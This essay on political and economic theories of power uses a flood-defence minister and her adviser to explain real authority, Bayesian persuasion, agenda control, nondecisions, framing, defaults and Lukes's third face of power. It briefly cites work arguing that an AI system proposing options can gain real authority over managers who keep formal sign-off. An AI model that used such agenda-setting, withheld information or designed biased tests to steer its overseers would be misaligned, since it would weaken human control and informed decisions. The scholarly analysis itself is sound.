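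By Dahl's measure, the adviser has a lot of power over the choice of site, because when only the adviser is informed, the recommended site gets its barrier if the adviser speaks up and nothing happens otherwise. As with the flood budget, it is better to compare the adviser with another adviser, in this case one who works equally hard and shares all the decision-maker's aims. That adviser would bring her 0.84B before costs, which is 0.192B more than she gets from this adviser, whose aims differ from hers. In the simplest case, 19.2% of her decisions go to a site she would have turned down had she known the facts.

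The minister accepted this risk knowingly and would hire the same adviser again, which someone might cite to argue that she keeps the power. But these facts concern whether the arrangement is good for her, not who has power. A patient who consents to an anaesthetic has good reasons and still does not control the operation. If we separate power from interests, as Baldwin recommends, the minister can benefit from the arrangement while the adviser has power over the site.

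The pluralist method of counting who wins open disagreements would miss this power. The minister and adviser disagree openly only when both know the facts and favour different options, which happens in 0.2 × 0.8 × 0.3 = 4.8% of cases, and the minister wins all of them. Aghion and Tirole suggest counting how often superiors overrule their subordinates, but warn that a subordinate who expects to lose may never make the proposal. They would also look at whom the decisions benefit and who in the organisation gets courted, a test Schmitt would have recognised.

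In the model, the adviser also has a reason for the secrecy that Weber described. An adviser may have early information that would make the minister's own study easier. If she learns the facts, she chooses her favourite site, which in the simplest case is worth 0.7b to the adviser on average. If she doesn't, the adviser can expect 0.8b, because they have an 80% chance of knowing the facts and then get the site they want. The adviser therefore withholds the information, but would share it if congruence were above 0.8 and effort were the same.

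### What enlarges the adviser's authority

The adviser also chooses how hard to work, and works until the marginal cost of effort equals (1 − E)b. The more the minister studies the sites herself, the less the adviser works, because she is more likely to overrule whatever the adviser finds. This gives the minister a reason to know less. Suppose the adviser's effort costs be²/2, so that the minister would actually choose an effort of 0.2 and the adviser 0.8. Now suppose the minister takes on more duties, which raises her cost of studying the sites from 1.1BE² to 1.85BE².

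| Congruence | Minister's workload | Adviser decides | Minister decides | Minister's payoff after costs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.7 | Lighter | 64% | 20% | 0.60B |
| 0.7 | Heavier | 81% | 10% | 0.65B |
| 0.3 | Lighter | 40% | 37% | 0.34B |
| 0.3 | Heavier | 63% | 21% | 0.32B |

A busier minister loses control to her adviser whether congruence is 0.7 or 0.3. At 0.7 she is better off, because the adviser works harder when the minister is less likely to interfere, but at 0.3 she is worse off. An adviser's growing authority therefore doesn't by itself show whether the minister is worse off.

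In Aghion and Tirole's model, the best-run organisation is always overloaded, meaning that one more subordinate would reduce profits if everyone else's effort stayed the same. The superior takes on the extra subordinate because being too busy makes her promise not to interfere believable. A promise to play golf instead would not be believable, since she could always come back to the office and start checking. *Behavioural feasible set* (2026) applies the same reasoning to AI, arguing that a system that proposes the options can acquire real authority while managers keep formal sign-off.

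Urgency has a similar effect. Suppose the minister can study a proposal only after receiving it, and every week of study delays the benefit. If the project will be useful only for a short time, she checks it quickly and signs, and if congruence is high enough she signs without checking. Aghion and Tirole give the example of outside members of a thesis jury, who usually have to accept the thesis if they take no interest in it until it arrives. An adviser whose favourite differs from the minister's might therefore be tempted to submit the papers late, but the delay could make her suspicious and lead her to look more closely.

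Having many superiors can also help the adviser. If several ministers share the benefits of a project, each may leave the checking to the others. But if a modest amount of checking takes each minister little effort, more ministers can mean more scrutiny. The effect is harder to predict when ministers want different things. They have reasons to check for themselves and to veto each other's choices, but an adviser may be able to play them off against one another.

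Finally, a minister may accept an adviser's recommendation to protect her reputation with future advisers. Suppose she has learned the facts and knows that the recommended site is only second best. If she will work with many advisers, she may approve it anyway so that later ones keep working hard, and overrule them only when a recommendation would do her real harm. Aghion and Tirole distinguish this from rubber-stamping because she knows what she is approving, though an outsider who saw only her signature could not tell the difference.

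Much of this depends on the assumption that a superior's effort makes a subordinate's effort less useful. Orzach and Quist (2024), in *Managerial Intervention, Employee Motivation, and Collaboration*, suggest that the usual link between delegation and motivation may largely come from how economists built their models. They cite Steve Jobs, who once asked for 50 versions of a cardboard box before he approved one. Designers at Apple often said his interventions motivated them. In Orzach and Quist's own model, the employee finds an idea and the manager then investigates it. If the two want similar things and the investigation is valuable, the manager's work helps the employee by weeding out ideas that would be bad for both.

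The minister can therefore read the papers closely without necessarily discouraging a good adviser. The adviser still has real authority whenever the minister signs without having learned the facts. But where the two sides' efforts support each other, the minister can take back control without getting lazier advice, so the case for staying ignorant is much weaker.

### When the adviser designs the inquiry

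*Bayesian Persuasion* (Kamenica and Gentzkow, 2011) shows that even an adviser who starts out knowing no more than the decision-maker can have a large effect by choosing what kind of inquiry to carry out, despite having to report the full result honestly. In the paper's example, a prosecutor decides which witnesses to call and which forensic tests to order before a perfectly rational judge.

The same numbers can be applied to flood defences. Suppose 30% of the proposals that reach the minister are good and 70% are bad, and nobody can tell which without a test. The minister wants to approve the good ones and reject the bad ones, and considers both kinds of mistake equally serious. She therefore approves a proposal if it is at least as likely to be good as bad, so without a test she rejects everything. The adviser wants as many approvals as possible.

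A perfect test would get 30% approved, but a worse test does better for the adviser. Let every good proposal pass, along with a share q of the bad ones. The probability that a proposal is good, given that it passed, is

0.3 / (0.3 + 0.7q).

The minister approves proposals that pass the test only if at least half of them are good, so q, the share of bad proposals that pass, can be as high as 3/7. With that test, 30% of all proposals are good and pass, and another 30% are bad and pass. The minister approves 60%, although she knows that only 30% are good, how the test works and why the adviser chose it. No test could get more than 60% approved, because at least half of the approved proposals must be good and only 30% of all proposals are.

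The minister is no better off than if she had rejected everything. She would then have been right about the 70% of proposals that are bad. With the test, she is right about the 30% that are good and pass and the 40% that are bad and fail, also 70% in total. When a proposal passes she is exactly indifferent, and Kamenica and Gentzkow assume that she then does what the adviser wants. The result barely changes without this assumption. If the adviser lets through 42% of the bad proposals instead of 3/7 (about 43%), she strictly prefers to approve those that pass, and still approves 59.4% of all proposals.

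In Aghion and Tirole's example, the minister gave up control and got much better decisions in return. Here she gets nothing, and the adviser takes the entire gain from the test. The bias is in the choice of what to find out, so she has no bias in the reporting to correct for, because every reported result is true.

The adviser's advantage depends on the minister facing a yes-or-no choice. She was already going to reject the proposal, so weak evidence in favour turns her rejection into an approval, while evidence against changes nothing. If she were choosing a flood budget and always set it at the amount she expected to be needed, no test could raise her average spending, just as biased advice could not raise the average decision in Crawford and Sobel's model.

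The adviser must also be unable to hide or change the result. *Persuasion via Weak Institutions* studies what happens when the interested party can, with some probability, secretly replace the official report with a message of their choice. Suppose the flood adviser can do this one time in five and then always reports a pass. The adviser can offset the minister's suspicion by choosing a stricter official test, which passes only 2/7 of the bad proposals. Counting the replaced reports, 3/7 of the bad proposals still get a pass, as before, and the minister still approves 60%. If the chance of tampering exceeds 3/7, even a perfect official test leaves too many false passes, and she goes back to rejecting everything.

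An adviser can therefore gain from an honest laboratory, a published method and an independent auditor, as long as the adviser still chooses the test. The minister gains much more if she chooses it herself. With a perfect test, she would approve only the 30% that are good and be right every time, and the adviser would get half as many approvals.

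## The case that choosing the options is power

In the examples so far, the minister has always known whether she was setting a budget between 0 and 100, choosing a site from a list, or approving or rejecting a proposal. Somebody had to turn the problem of flooding into those questions, and some political scientists think that controlling which questions reach her is itself a form of power.

### Keeping a matter from being decided

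The American political scientist E. E. Schattschneider wrote in *The Semi-Sovereign People* (1960) that every organisation is open to some kinds of conflict and closed to others. He called this the mobilization of bias. For example, if a ministry's flood budget forms have lines for sea walls and river banks but none for moving houses away from the river, relocation fails to come up every year, even if nobody meant to exclude it.

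Peter Bachrach and Morton Baratz used the idea against both sides of the dispute about who ran American cities. Their *Two Faces of Power* (1962) argued that the sociologists had seen neither face of power and the pluralists only one. Both sides had missed the ability to keep an issue from coming up for decision. *Decisions and Nondecisions* (1963) called this nondecision-making and described it as limiting decisions to "safe" issues by manipulating a community's values, myths, institutions and procedures. A minister who considers relocation and turns it down has made a decision, but if the dominant values and rules stop anyone from bringing it to her, the result is a nondecision.

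Their example comes from a study of a small town under the pseudonym Springdale. The school administrators there had serious grievances. But the town held rural values, had few professionals among its leaders and traditionally settled everything by unanimous vote, so the administrators kept their complaints to themselves and nobody had to refuse them anything.

In their 1970 book *Power and Poverty*, Bachrach and Baratz list ways to stop a demand, starting with the crudest, which is force against the people who raise it. Opponents can also threaten those people or win them over with a seat on a committee. They can invoke a rule or precedent against the demand, call it unpatriotic, or refer it for endless study. They can also change the rules to make such demands harder to raise. An adviser cannot use force and can make few threats, but can use a version of most of the other methods.

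An adviser's simplest method is omission, as when the flood papers leave out a budget of 40. A bolder adviser mentions 40 but calls it infeasible, citing a rule that all new defences must withstand a once-in-a-century flood. This works best when the claim is half true, because "infeasible" often means that someone, possibly the minister, would have to change a regulation. The adviser can also agree that 40 deserves proper consideration, but commission a study that arrives a week after the budget closes. Another method is to list every option but still leave little choice, by putting a favourite of 60 between 10 and 90. American officials' options papers on Vietnam became notorious for this.

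Bachrach and Baratz's own definition of power fits these cases badly. It requires a conflict in which one party gives way for fear of a sanction, and the adviser threatens nobody. If someone hides a demand so well that the other person complies without noticing it, they call that manipulation, which they class as a kind of force. Dahl's definition requires no threat, so it covers the adviser easily. Dahl, the pluralists' leading theorist, had also written about control of agendas in a 1953 book with Charles Lindblom, as Baldwin points out.

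An omission can also be evidence of the minister's power over the adviser. The adviser may be one of Dahl's chameleons, who drops the budget of 40 because the minister once shouted at somebody who suggested it. An adviser who dropped it to get 60 would produce the same papers.

### Whether anyone can observe a nondecision

Critics doubted that anyone could study things that don't happen. Wolfinger (1971), in *Nondecisions and the Study of Local Politics*, observed that no scholar, including the two who introduced the idea, had done research explicitly on nondecisions. He blamed the concept itself, which he thought relied on unrealistic assumptions about politics and required data that researchers could hardly ever get. He argued that even the data they could get would not support sensible conclusions about who had power.

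Wolfinger was also scathing about the definition in *Power and Poverty*, where a nondecision is a decision that suppresses or thwarts a challenge to the decision-maker's values or interests. This seems to mean that decision-makers produce a nondecision whenever they win. The concept rules out very little. In their Baltimore research, Bachrach and Baratz counted as nondecisions both the appointment of conservatives to city boards and the appointment of liberal majorities to city task forces. They even included a business association's warm support for racial integration, on the grounds that this support helped keep middle-class and militant black residents apart.

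In *Nondecisions and Power*, Debnam (1975) made a narrower objection that matters more for advisers. He argued that Bachrach and Baratz had failed to distinguish covert control, in which somebody deliberately suppresses an issue, from the general mobilization of bias, which may not be anybody's doing. He also thought that ordinary research on decisions could cover whatever was sound in the idea.

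Bachrach and Baratz had anticipated part of this in 1963. They conceded that nobody can see a nondecision, but argued that researchers can study the process by observing the grievance and the rules and values that suppress it. In their reply to Debnam, *Power and Its Two Faces Revisited* (1975), they accused him of contradicting himself by holding both that decision research could observe nondecisions and that they were unobservable non-events. They also restated the concept's main assumption, that in a reasonably stable political system the people who mainly exercise power are those who shape or reinforce its norms, precedents, institutions and procedures, rather than those who make decisions or set agendas.

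The charge of contradiction is fair, but it doesn't answer Debnam's complaint about conflating two things. The restated assumption also makes most advisers look less important. An adviser who picks three budgets for a list matters far less than whoever wrote the rule that no budget may go to a minister without costings. The reply also left open whether Bachrach and Baratz's idea of interests was too narrow for cases in which nobody dissents even in private. They suspected it was, which was Lukes's criticism of them.

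These difficulties are smaller in an adviser's office than in a city, because offices keep records. If the second draft of the flood papers contains a costed budget of 40 and the final version does not, an investigator can find out who removed it, when, and what reason they gave at the time. That would be evidence of covert control. If no draft mentioned relocation, and neither do the papers of comparable ministries, the adviser probably shares a bias with everyone else in the field. Such records are more useful than interviews. Bachrach and Baratz warned that direct questions would achieve little, since the people involved may not know what happened or may want to conceal it.

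Even a deleted option does not prove that the adviser was trying to control the decision. The engineers may have found that walls built for 40 would collapse, or the minister may have said privately that she would never go so low. And where everyone knows what the head of the department will accept, nobody drafts the other options, so there is no deletion to find. The best evidence would be the minister's choice after a rival official restores the missing option or somebody leaks the draft. If she still chooses 60, the adviser's attempt to control the decision had no effect.

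### Take it or leave it

Economists have worked out how much an agenda setter, who chooses the options and their order, can gain when the principal can only say yes or no. *Political Resource Allocation, Controlled Agendas, and the Status Quo* (Romer and Rosenthal, 1978) gives the standard model, in which an official such as a school superintendent proposes a budget and residents vote on it in a local referendum. If they vote no, spending goes to a fallback level set by law. The model assumes no uncertainty, so the official knows what the voters want.

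Suppose the model has a single minister in place of the voters. Her ideal flood budget is 50, and she dislikes being above it as much as being below it by the same amount. The adviser's ideal is 90. If the minister rejects the adviser's proposal, the budget falls back to 20, 30 points below her ideal. She therefore accepts anything up to 30 points above it, and the adviser proposes 80. She is indifferent between 80 and the fallback, and the model assumes that she then says yes. But a proposal of 79 would leave her strictly better off than the fallback and give the adviser nearly as much.

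For any fallback q below 50, the most she will accept is 100 − q. The adviser proposes that figure or 90, whichever is lower.

| Fallback if she says no | Range she will accept | What the adviser gets | Distance from her ideal |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 to 100 | 90 | 40 |
| 20 | 20 to 80 | 80 | 30 |
| 40 | 40 to 60 | 60 | 10 |
| 55 | 45 to 55 | 55 | 5 |

The worse the fallback is for her, the more the adviser can get. Once the fallback is at or above her ideal, the adviser can't use it as a threat and can do no better than leave it in place. If she may amend the proposal, she changes it to 50 and the adviser's advantage disappears, whatever the fallback is.

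In Aghion and Tirole's model, the minister gave way because she did not know which sites were safe. This minister knows everything the adviser knows. She can see that 80 is too high and knows why the adviser proposed it, but she signs because the only alternative is 20. An adviser who shared her aims would have proposed 50. By proposing 80, this adviser moves the budget 30 points in their own favour and leaves her no better off than if she had received no proposal.

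A principal can therefore gain by giving up part of her right to decide. If every pound needs the minister's approval, the fallback is zero and she ends up with 90, but if the law lets the department spend 40 without asking her, she ends up with 60. Some American politicians wanted to control spending by making agencies justify their whole budgets from zero every few years. Romer and Rosenthal warned that, as long as the agencies wrote the proposals, the threat of a zero budget for something that everybody wanted would help the agencies.

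Romer and Rosenthal give another example in which a highway department proposes to replace an old bridge. In an ordinary cost-benefit analysis, the best size for the new bridge doesn't depend on the condition of the old one. In their model, the worse the old bridge is, the more expensive a replacement voters will approve. They assume that the setter cannot change the fallback. An adviser who can, perhaps by letting a maintenance contract lapse, would have an obvious reason to do so.

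Oregon's school budget votes provided a test of the model. Until 1987, a district that lost its budget vote fell back to a legally fixed amount that was often zero or very low. From 1987 to 1990, a "safety net" guaranteed at least the previous year's spending in cash terms. Corcoran, Romer and Rosenthal, in *The twilight of the setter?*, found that the safety net sharply limited districts' ability to win approval for relatively large budgets by threatening voters with the fallback. This is unusually good evidence because the change was to the fallback itself, which is supposed to be the source of the agenda setter's power in the model.

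The setter model tells us less about ministries, where the rules are looser. Rosenthal later wrote, in *The Setter Model*, that the model puts "enormous, restrictive structure" on politics. Most ministers are allowed to cross out 80 and write 50. That right is worth little when there is a deadline and each option takes a great deal of preparation, so the model applies best to those decisions. Sending the papers back to the same adviser doesn't help much either, because both know that on the last day the minister will again have to choose between 80 and 20. Asking a different adviser does help if the minister does it early enough.

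The model also assumes that voters understand what they are voting on. Lupia (1992) drops that assumption. In his version, voters know more about the status quo than about the new proposal and are unsure what the setter wants, but they may learn from credible endorsements. A minister who doesn't understand a flood scheme may likewise learn a good deal from the treasury's view of it.

### The order of votes

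An adviser to a cabinet or board may be able to control its decision without leaving out any option. Suppose three ministers must choose between a sea wall, river banks and relocation, and they rank the options as follows.

| | Favourite | Second | Last |
|---|---|---|---|
| Minister A | Wall | Banks | Relocation |
| Minister B | Banks | Relocation | Wall |
| Minister C | Relocation | Wall | Banks |

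Two of the three prefer the wall to the banks, two prefer the banks to relocation, and two prefer relocation to the wall. Each minister's ranking is consistent, but the majority's preferences form a cycle. An official who wants the wall can schedule a vote between banks and relocation, which banks will win, and then a vote between banks and the wall, which the wall will win. If ministers always vote for the option they prefer, the option introduced last will win.

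Minister B, who likes the wall least, can prevent this by voting for relocation in the opening round, because relocation would then beat the wall. To get the wall, the official now needs a different order, with an opening vote between the wall and relocation and the winner facing the banks. Ministers who look ahead know that the wall would beat the banks and that relocation would lose to the banks, so the opening vote is in effect a choice between the wall and the banks. Minister C, who likes relocation best, votes for the wall to avoid the banks, and the wall wins. The official can still get any of the three results, but has to know whether the ministers think ahead.

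In 1976 Richard McKelvey proved that a series of majority votes can lead from any option to any other, including options that everyone dislikes, unless the voters' ideals happen to be balanced in a very special way. His result applies when options differ in at least two respects, such as the amounts for walls and for banks, and voters prefer whatever is closer to their own ideal. To see how this can happen, suppose three ministers are about to split a fund of 100 into 34, 33 and 33.

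| Proposal | A gets | B gets | C gets | Official's department gets | Who votes for it |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | 34 | 33 | 33 | 0 | |
| First vote | 50 | 50 | 0 | 0 | A and B |
| Second vote | 0 | 55 | 5 | 40 | B and C |
| Third vote | 1 | 0 | 6 | 93 | A and C |

At each vote, two ministers gain something and approve the proposal. After three votes, all of them are much worse off than when they started.

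Real ministers would surely see this coming, but foresight protects them less than theorists long thought. *Agendas and the Control of Political Outcomes* (1987) reports the earlier view that a setter is close to a dictator when everyone votes sincerely but much weaker when they vote strategically. It then shows that the setter's influence over strategic voters grows once agendas can take all the forms that ordinary parliamentary practice allows. *Who Controls the Agenda Controls the Legislature* (Ali, Bernheim and colleagues, 2023) goes further. In its model, the setter proposes one policy after another, adapting each to what has already passed, and cannot make binding promises about later proposals. Even with sophisticated voters, she gets her favourite outcome in every equilibrium, whatever policy she starts from, under a condition on preferences that holds for many problems of dividing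 money.

The political scientist William Riker used McKelvey's result to argue that the outcome of a vote may reflect the skill of whoever arranged it as much as the wishes of the voters. In one of his cases, the Roman Senate had to decide what to do with the freedmen of a consul who had been found dead. Some senators wanted to execute them, some to banish them and some, including Pliny the Younger, to acquit them. Acquittal had the most supporters of the three options, but Pliny expected it to lose if the Senate first voted on guilt, so he persuaded the Senate to vote on all three at once. The leader of those who favoured execution then switched to banishment with most of his followers, and banishment won despite Pliny's control of the procedure.

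Gerry Mackie re-examined Riker's historical cases in *Democracy Defended* (2003) and argued that few, if any, involved a genuine cycle. If Mackie is right, the theorems describe something that seldom happens in legislatures. Cycles also require at least three voters, so an adviser cannot have this kind of power over a single minister with consistent preferences. But someone has to set the order of votes for any committee, and when preferences do cycle, that order determines the outcome. Romer and Rosenthal see this as an advantage of controlled agendas, since they always produce a decision.

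### The flying club

An agenda can change the result even when one option would beat every other in a straight vote. Plott and Levine (1978) studied this in *A Model of Agenda Influence on Committee Decisions* after trying it themselves. They belonged to a large flying club that was about to vote on the size and composition of its aircraft fleet. Earlier meetings had cut hundreds of thousands of possible fleets to a few hundred, about which members had strong and conflicting opinions. The club was to meet once and decide by majority vote. Plott and Levine had a chance to shape the agenda, so they designed one to lead to the fleet they wanted, and the club chose that fleet.

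They had members vote between groups of options. To see how this works, suppose a much smaller club has five members. Two want only large aircraft, two want only small ones, and one wants a mixed fleet. The first four all rank the mixed fleet second, and the fifth prefers all large to all small. The mixed fleet would beat either of the others by three votes to two.

Now suppose the agenda begins by asking whether the fleet should have one type of aircraft or several. Four of the five members most prefer a fleet with one type, so they vote for that. The next question is which type, and large wins by three to two. If the agenda had begun by asking whether the club should have any large aircraft, the answer would have been yes by three to two, and the mixed fleet would then have beaten the all-large fleet. Both opening questions sound sensible, and the members who lose have little to object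 to, since a real majority decided every vote.

The trick fails if members vote differently. A member who mainly wants to avoid their least favourite fleet would vote against "one type", because that group contains it. Plott and Levine therefore assume that each member follows one of several rules with some probability, such as backing the group that contains their favourite or avoiding the group that contains their worst option. The agenda designer then has to predict how many members will follow each rule.

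A single success at a club could have been luck. Plott and Levine therefore ran committees in the laboratory, where they paid members according to which option won and so knew everybody's preferences. They changed the agenda but not the preferences, and the committees' choices largely changed as the model predicted. Plott and Levine concluded that the club's decision could not be dismissed as accidental, but added that nobody yet knew the limits of this influence. One limit is probably how much members know about each other's preferences. In the small club, members who want small aircraft would learn from a show of hands before the meeting that they were going to lose, and they would then do better to vote for a mixed fleet at the start. In experiments published in 1989, Catherine Eckel and Charles Holt found that committee members voted sincerely at first but learned to vote strategically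 after meeting repeatedly on the same agenda.

### Wording and defaults

An adviser who must list every option still has to describe them. In a 1981 experiment, Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman asked people to choose between two programmes against a disease that would otherwise kill 600. When people were told that one programme would save 200 for certain and the other had a one-third chance of saving all 600, 72% chose the certain programme. Other participants read about the same programmes in terms of deaths, with 400 people certain to die under one and a one-third chance that nobody would die under the other. Only 22% of them chose the certain programme.

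Psychologists call this a framing effect. A large replication project in 2014 found it again, at about half the original size. How to interpret it is less settled. David Mandel reported the same year that many participants took "200 will be saved" to mean at least 200, and that the effect disappeared in his study when the text said exactly 200. On that reading, the wording partly changes what people believe about the options.

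Framing also affects experts. In 1982 Barbara McNeil and colleagues gave patients, students and doctors statistics on two treatments for lung cancer. Surgery offers a better chance of long-term survival than radiation, but carries an immediate risk of death that radiation does not. About 18% chose radiation when the statistics gave the share of patients who survived, and 44% did when they gave the share who died. The doctors were no less affected than the others.

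Adding an option can change how people see the rest, so an adviser might put a favourite between two extremes. Itamar Simonson and Tversky (1992) asked people to choose between a camera at about $170 and another at about $240, and they split evenly. When a third camera at about $470 was available, 57% chose the $240 camera and 22% chose the cheapest. A person with fixed preferences might switch to the new camera but would have no reason to move from the cheapest to the middle one. A budget of 90 can therefore help an adviser who wants 60, even if nobody would choose 90.

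Defaults, which determine what happens if the principal does nothing, often have larger effects. Brigitte Madrian and Dennis Shea (2001) studied an American company that began to enrol new employees in its pension plan automatically. Participation rose from 49% to 86%, although anyone could still join or leave. Many also kept the contribution rate and investment fund that the company had picked. Jon Jachimowicz and colleagues (2019) combined 58 studies of defaults and found a fairly large average effect of 0.68 standard deviations, with wide variation. The effect was stronger where people took the default as a recommendation. To that extent a default is a kind of advice, and a principal who distrusts the adviser could discount it.

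In 2022 Stephanie Mertens and colleagues pooled more than 200 studies of nudges, which change how choices are presented without changing the options or incentives. They found an average effect of 0.43 standard deviations, along with signs that journals had favoured positive results. The same year, Maximilian Maier and colleagues reanalysed the data, corrected for this publication bias, and estimated an average effect of 0.04, close to zero. They said the true effects seemed to vary a great deal, so some nudges might work even if the average one does not.

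Another study from 2022 supports the sceptics about the average effect of nudges. Stefano DellaVigna and Elizabeth Linos compared trials in academic journals with all the trials, published or not, that two large American "nudge units" had run. The journal trials raised the behaviour in question by 8.7 percentage points on average, and the nudge units' trials by 1.4. But few of the nudge units' trials changed a default, which is what happens when people do nothing. Most altered letters, emails and reminders, so we can learn little from their average about the effect of changing a default. The evidence for defaults is much better than the evidence for nudges in general, and an adviser who can write "the department will proceed unless the minister objects by Friday" has a stronger tool than one who can only choose the wording.

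Most of these studies involve members of the public, who may care less about the choice than a minister would. Lior Sheffer and colleagues (2018) ran experiments on serving politicians in Belgium, Canada and Israel and found that framing affected them more than it affected ordinary citizens. The politicians were also more inclined than the citizens to stay with a policy described as the status quo. Romer and Rosenthal's model takes the minister's ideal budget of 50 as given, but the figure she would name may depend on how the adviser put the question.

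## The case that shaping what people want is power

An adviser who can change which budget the minister wants doesn't need to inflate the forecasts or shorten the list of options. After two years of visits to flooded towns, the minister herself asks for a budget of 60. She hasn't lost an argument, a budget of 40 was always on the list, and if asked, she would say she had no complaint about her adviser.

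### Power without a grievance

In 1974 Lukes argued that existing accounts of power did not cover a case like this. The pluralists looked for people who openly wanted different things. Bachrach and Baratz also looked for complaints that never reached the agenda, but their approach still required a complaint. In *Power and Poverty* they wrote that without conflict, open or hidden, a researcher must presume that people agree, which rules out nondecision-making. If everyone seemed to accept the existing order, they saw no way to tell whether power had produced that acceptance, and they suggested that the problem might be one for a philosopher.

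Lukes replied that power can exist without conflict, though conflict makes it easier to see. He suggested that the supreme exercise of power is to give other people the desires you want them to have. People may have no grievance because they can't imagine an alternative, or because they think their position is natural or ordained by God. Lukes pointed out that Dahl had described something similar in *Who Governs?*. Dahl reported that in the early nineteenth century the people of New Haven believed, as the leading families did, that those families had a right to govern. He also wrote that leaders shape preferences as well as responding to them. Counting victories in open disputes cannot measure this influence.

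People who simply agreed would also have no grievances. Lukes therefore accepts that an investigator must show that people would otherwise have thought or acted differently, and how the powerful party prevented it.

### Dirty air in two steel towns

His main example is *The Un-Politics of Air Pollution* (1971), in which the political scientist Matthew Crenson asked why some American cities acted on air pollution much later than others. Crenson compared Gary and East Chicago, neighbouring cities in Indiana with similar populations and equally dirty air. East Chicago acted to clean its air in 1949, but Gary did not until 1962. US Steel had built Gary and dominated its economy, and the city had a strong party organisation. East Chicago had several steel companies and no strong party when it acted.

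According to Crenson, US Steel delayed air pollution controls in Gary while doing very little. For years nobody raised the issue, because people expected the company to object. When campaigners raised it, the company's executives agreed that dirty air was terrible and then took no position. One campaigner later said that an open fight would have helped. Crenson also interviewed political leaders in 51 cities and found that air pollution tended to make less progress as an issue where industry had a reputation for power.

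The 51-city result relies on reputations, which pluralists had criticised as evidence in Hunter's study of Atlanta. The objection is weaker here because, in Crenson's account, the reputation itself kept people quiet. His study is good evidence that a company can affect a decision without taking part in it.

The study is much weaker evidence that the company changed what anybody wanted. People in Gary may have wanted clean air but said nothing because they feared for their jobs. That would be a suppressed grievance of the kind Bachrach and Baratz described. Lukes places the study on the borderline between the second and third faces. He also assumes, in parentheses, that pollution controls would not have raised unemployment, and Baldwin objects that this is the central issue. A steelworker could prefer dirty air and a job to clean air and no job without being under any illusion.

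In 2005 Lukes replied, borrowing an idea from Dowding, that a bad set of options can work against people's wider interests even when they choose sensibly from it. The steelworkers might have been best served by national pollution controls, so that no town lost jobs to another. This seems right, but it explains the problem by the options the steelworkers had, without claiming that anyone changed what they wanted.

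### A valley in Appalachia

John Gaventa's *Power and Powerlessness* (1980) came closer to studying wants. It describes the Clear Fork Valley, on the border of Tennessee and Kentucky, where a British-owned company had held most of the land since the late nineteenth century. Many residents were poor, and Gaventa wanted to know why they so seldom protested. He mainly compared the valley at different times, from the company's arrival through the miners' struggles of the 1930s to the community campaigns of the 1970s. He also compared its miners with miners elsewhere. When reformers defeated Tony Boyle, the miners' union president, in 1972, miners in this part of the coalfields largely stayed loyal to him.

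Gaventa argued that the faces of power build on one another. The company and its allies won the early conflicts and then kept later complaints off the agenda. After enough defeats, people stopped making demands and came to see their situation as normal or their own fault. When the pressure on them weakened, some began to organise again.

Comparing one valley over time helps rule out the explanation that its people were simply fatalistic by culture. But when protest returned, residents may have recovered wants they had lost, or they may have wanted change all along and waited for a chance. James Scott defended the second reading for subordinate groups in general in *Domination and the Arts of Resistance* (1990), arguing that their outward deference hides dissent. Lukes replies that Scott's evidence comes mostly from slaves, serfs, prisoners and others under open coercion, who had good reason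 to pretend. He adds that the same person may pretend to accept some things and really accept others.

Gaventa's argument also suggests how control over options could become control over wants. The philosopher Jon Elster studied adaptive preferences, as in the fable of the fox who cannot reach the grapes and decides they are sour. A minister who never sees a costed budget below 50 may, after a few years, stop wanting one. Elster doubted that rulers could produce such resignation deliberately, because he thought it arises only as a by-product of something else. Lukes sees no reason why they could not, and thinks power need not be deliberate. An adviser who edits the lists only to win this year's budget could unintentionally change what the minister wants in later years.

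### Who knows what people really want

Anyone who says that power has turned people against their own interests needs an idea of what those interests are. In 1974 Lukes defined people's real interests by what they would choose if they were relatively autonomous and, in particular, independent of the party with power over them. By this definition, the minister's real interest is the budget she would choose without the adviser's influence.

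Polsby had already complained that an analyst who can assign "real" interests to a class can accuse it of false consciousness whenever it disagrees with the analyst. In 1997 Colin Hay similarly objected that Lukes pictured an enlightened academic looking down on people who have been fooled. The same danger exists in a ministry, where a treasury official who favours 40 can always claim that a minister who wants 60 has been manipulated.

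Ted Benton raised more practical difficulties in 1981. Nobody can say how much of an influence must be removed before a choice becomes genuine, and another influence may take its place. If the flood adviser left, the minister's next adviser might come from the treasury and spend two years introducing her to shopkeepers who struggle to pay their taxes. She might then want 40, and it isn't obvious why that would be her real preference. Benton also doubted that someone with a radically different upbringing would still be the same person, which makes it hard to say what *she* would have wanted.

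Lukes thinks evidence can still help. Researchers can watch what people do when power over them weakens or when they get a chance to escape it. He cites the Italian Marxist Antonio Gramsci, who noted that the Church suffered enormous losses when the French Revolution cut it off from its congregations. In India, many lower-caste groups took opportunities to rise, and many people at the bottom converted to religions that promised equality, though outside observers had often assumed the lower castes accepted their rank. Lukes admits that such evidence is indirect and never conclusive.

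The equivalent test for the minister would be to see what she wants after the adviser retires. If her concern about floods soon fades, the adviser was probably sustaining it. If it lasts, we learn much less, because both good education and thorough indoctrination can have lasting effects. Researchers can at least measure what people want before and after advice, and some have begun to do this with AI systems and people's moral values.

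Contentment is certainly an unreliable guide to people's interests. Lukes cites the economist Amartya Sen's example of a 1944 survey, taken the year after the Bengal famine began, that asked widows and widowers about their health. Women were considerably worse off in health and nutrition, yet only 2.5% of the widows described themselves as ill or in indifferent health, compared with 48.5% of the widowers. A doctor could check those answers, but nobody can check in the same way how much a minister ought to care about floods compared with taxes.

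In *How Are Ideologies False?*, the philosopher Brian Leiter separates mistakes about what is in a person's interest for its own sake from other mistakes about their interests, such as those about means. If the adviser has convinced the minister that a wall will save a town when it will not, an engineer can show her the error without claiming to know her aims better than she does. So the charge of arrogance applies mainly to critics who say that she is wrong about what is worth wanting in itself.

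In 2005 Lukes gave up on a single authoritative list of real interests. He said that what counts as a real interest depends on the purpose and framework of the explanation, which the investigator must defend. He also redefined false consciousness as the result of a power to mislead, which includes censorship, disinformation and making people believe an arrangement is natural when it could be different. This position is more modest, but two careful investigators with different frameworks may now disagree about whether the same minister is dominated. Lukes accepts this, and has always held that disputes about power are partly moral and political.

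### Lukes's revisions

In the second edition, Lukes no longer required that power do harm. He also stopped equating power with its exercise and treated it as a capacity that its holder may never use. He warned against equating power with resources such as wealth or weapons, since the United States had far more weapons than its opponents in Vietnam and still could not get its way.

An adviser whom the minister trusts completely may therefore have the power to change what she cares about, even if the adviser never tries to. A large staff and a weekly meeting may give an adviser no such power if the minister pays no attention. This makes the claim harder to test, because an investigator who finds no change in what the minister wants cannot tell whether the adviser lacked the power or did not use it.

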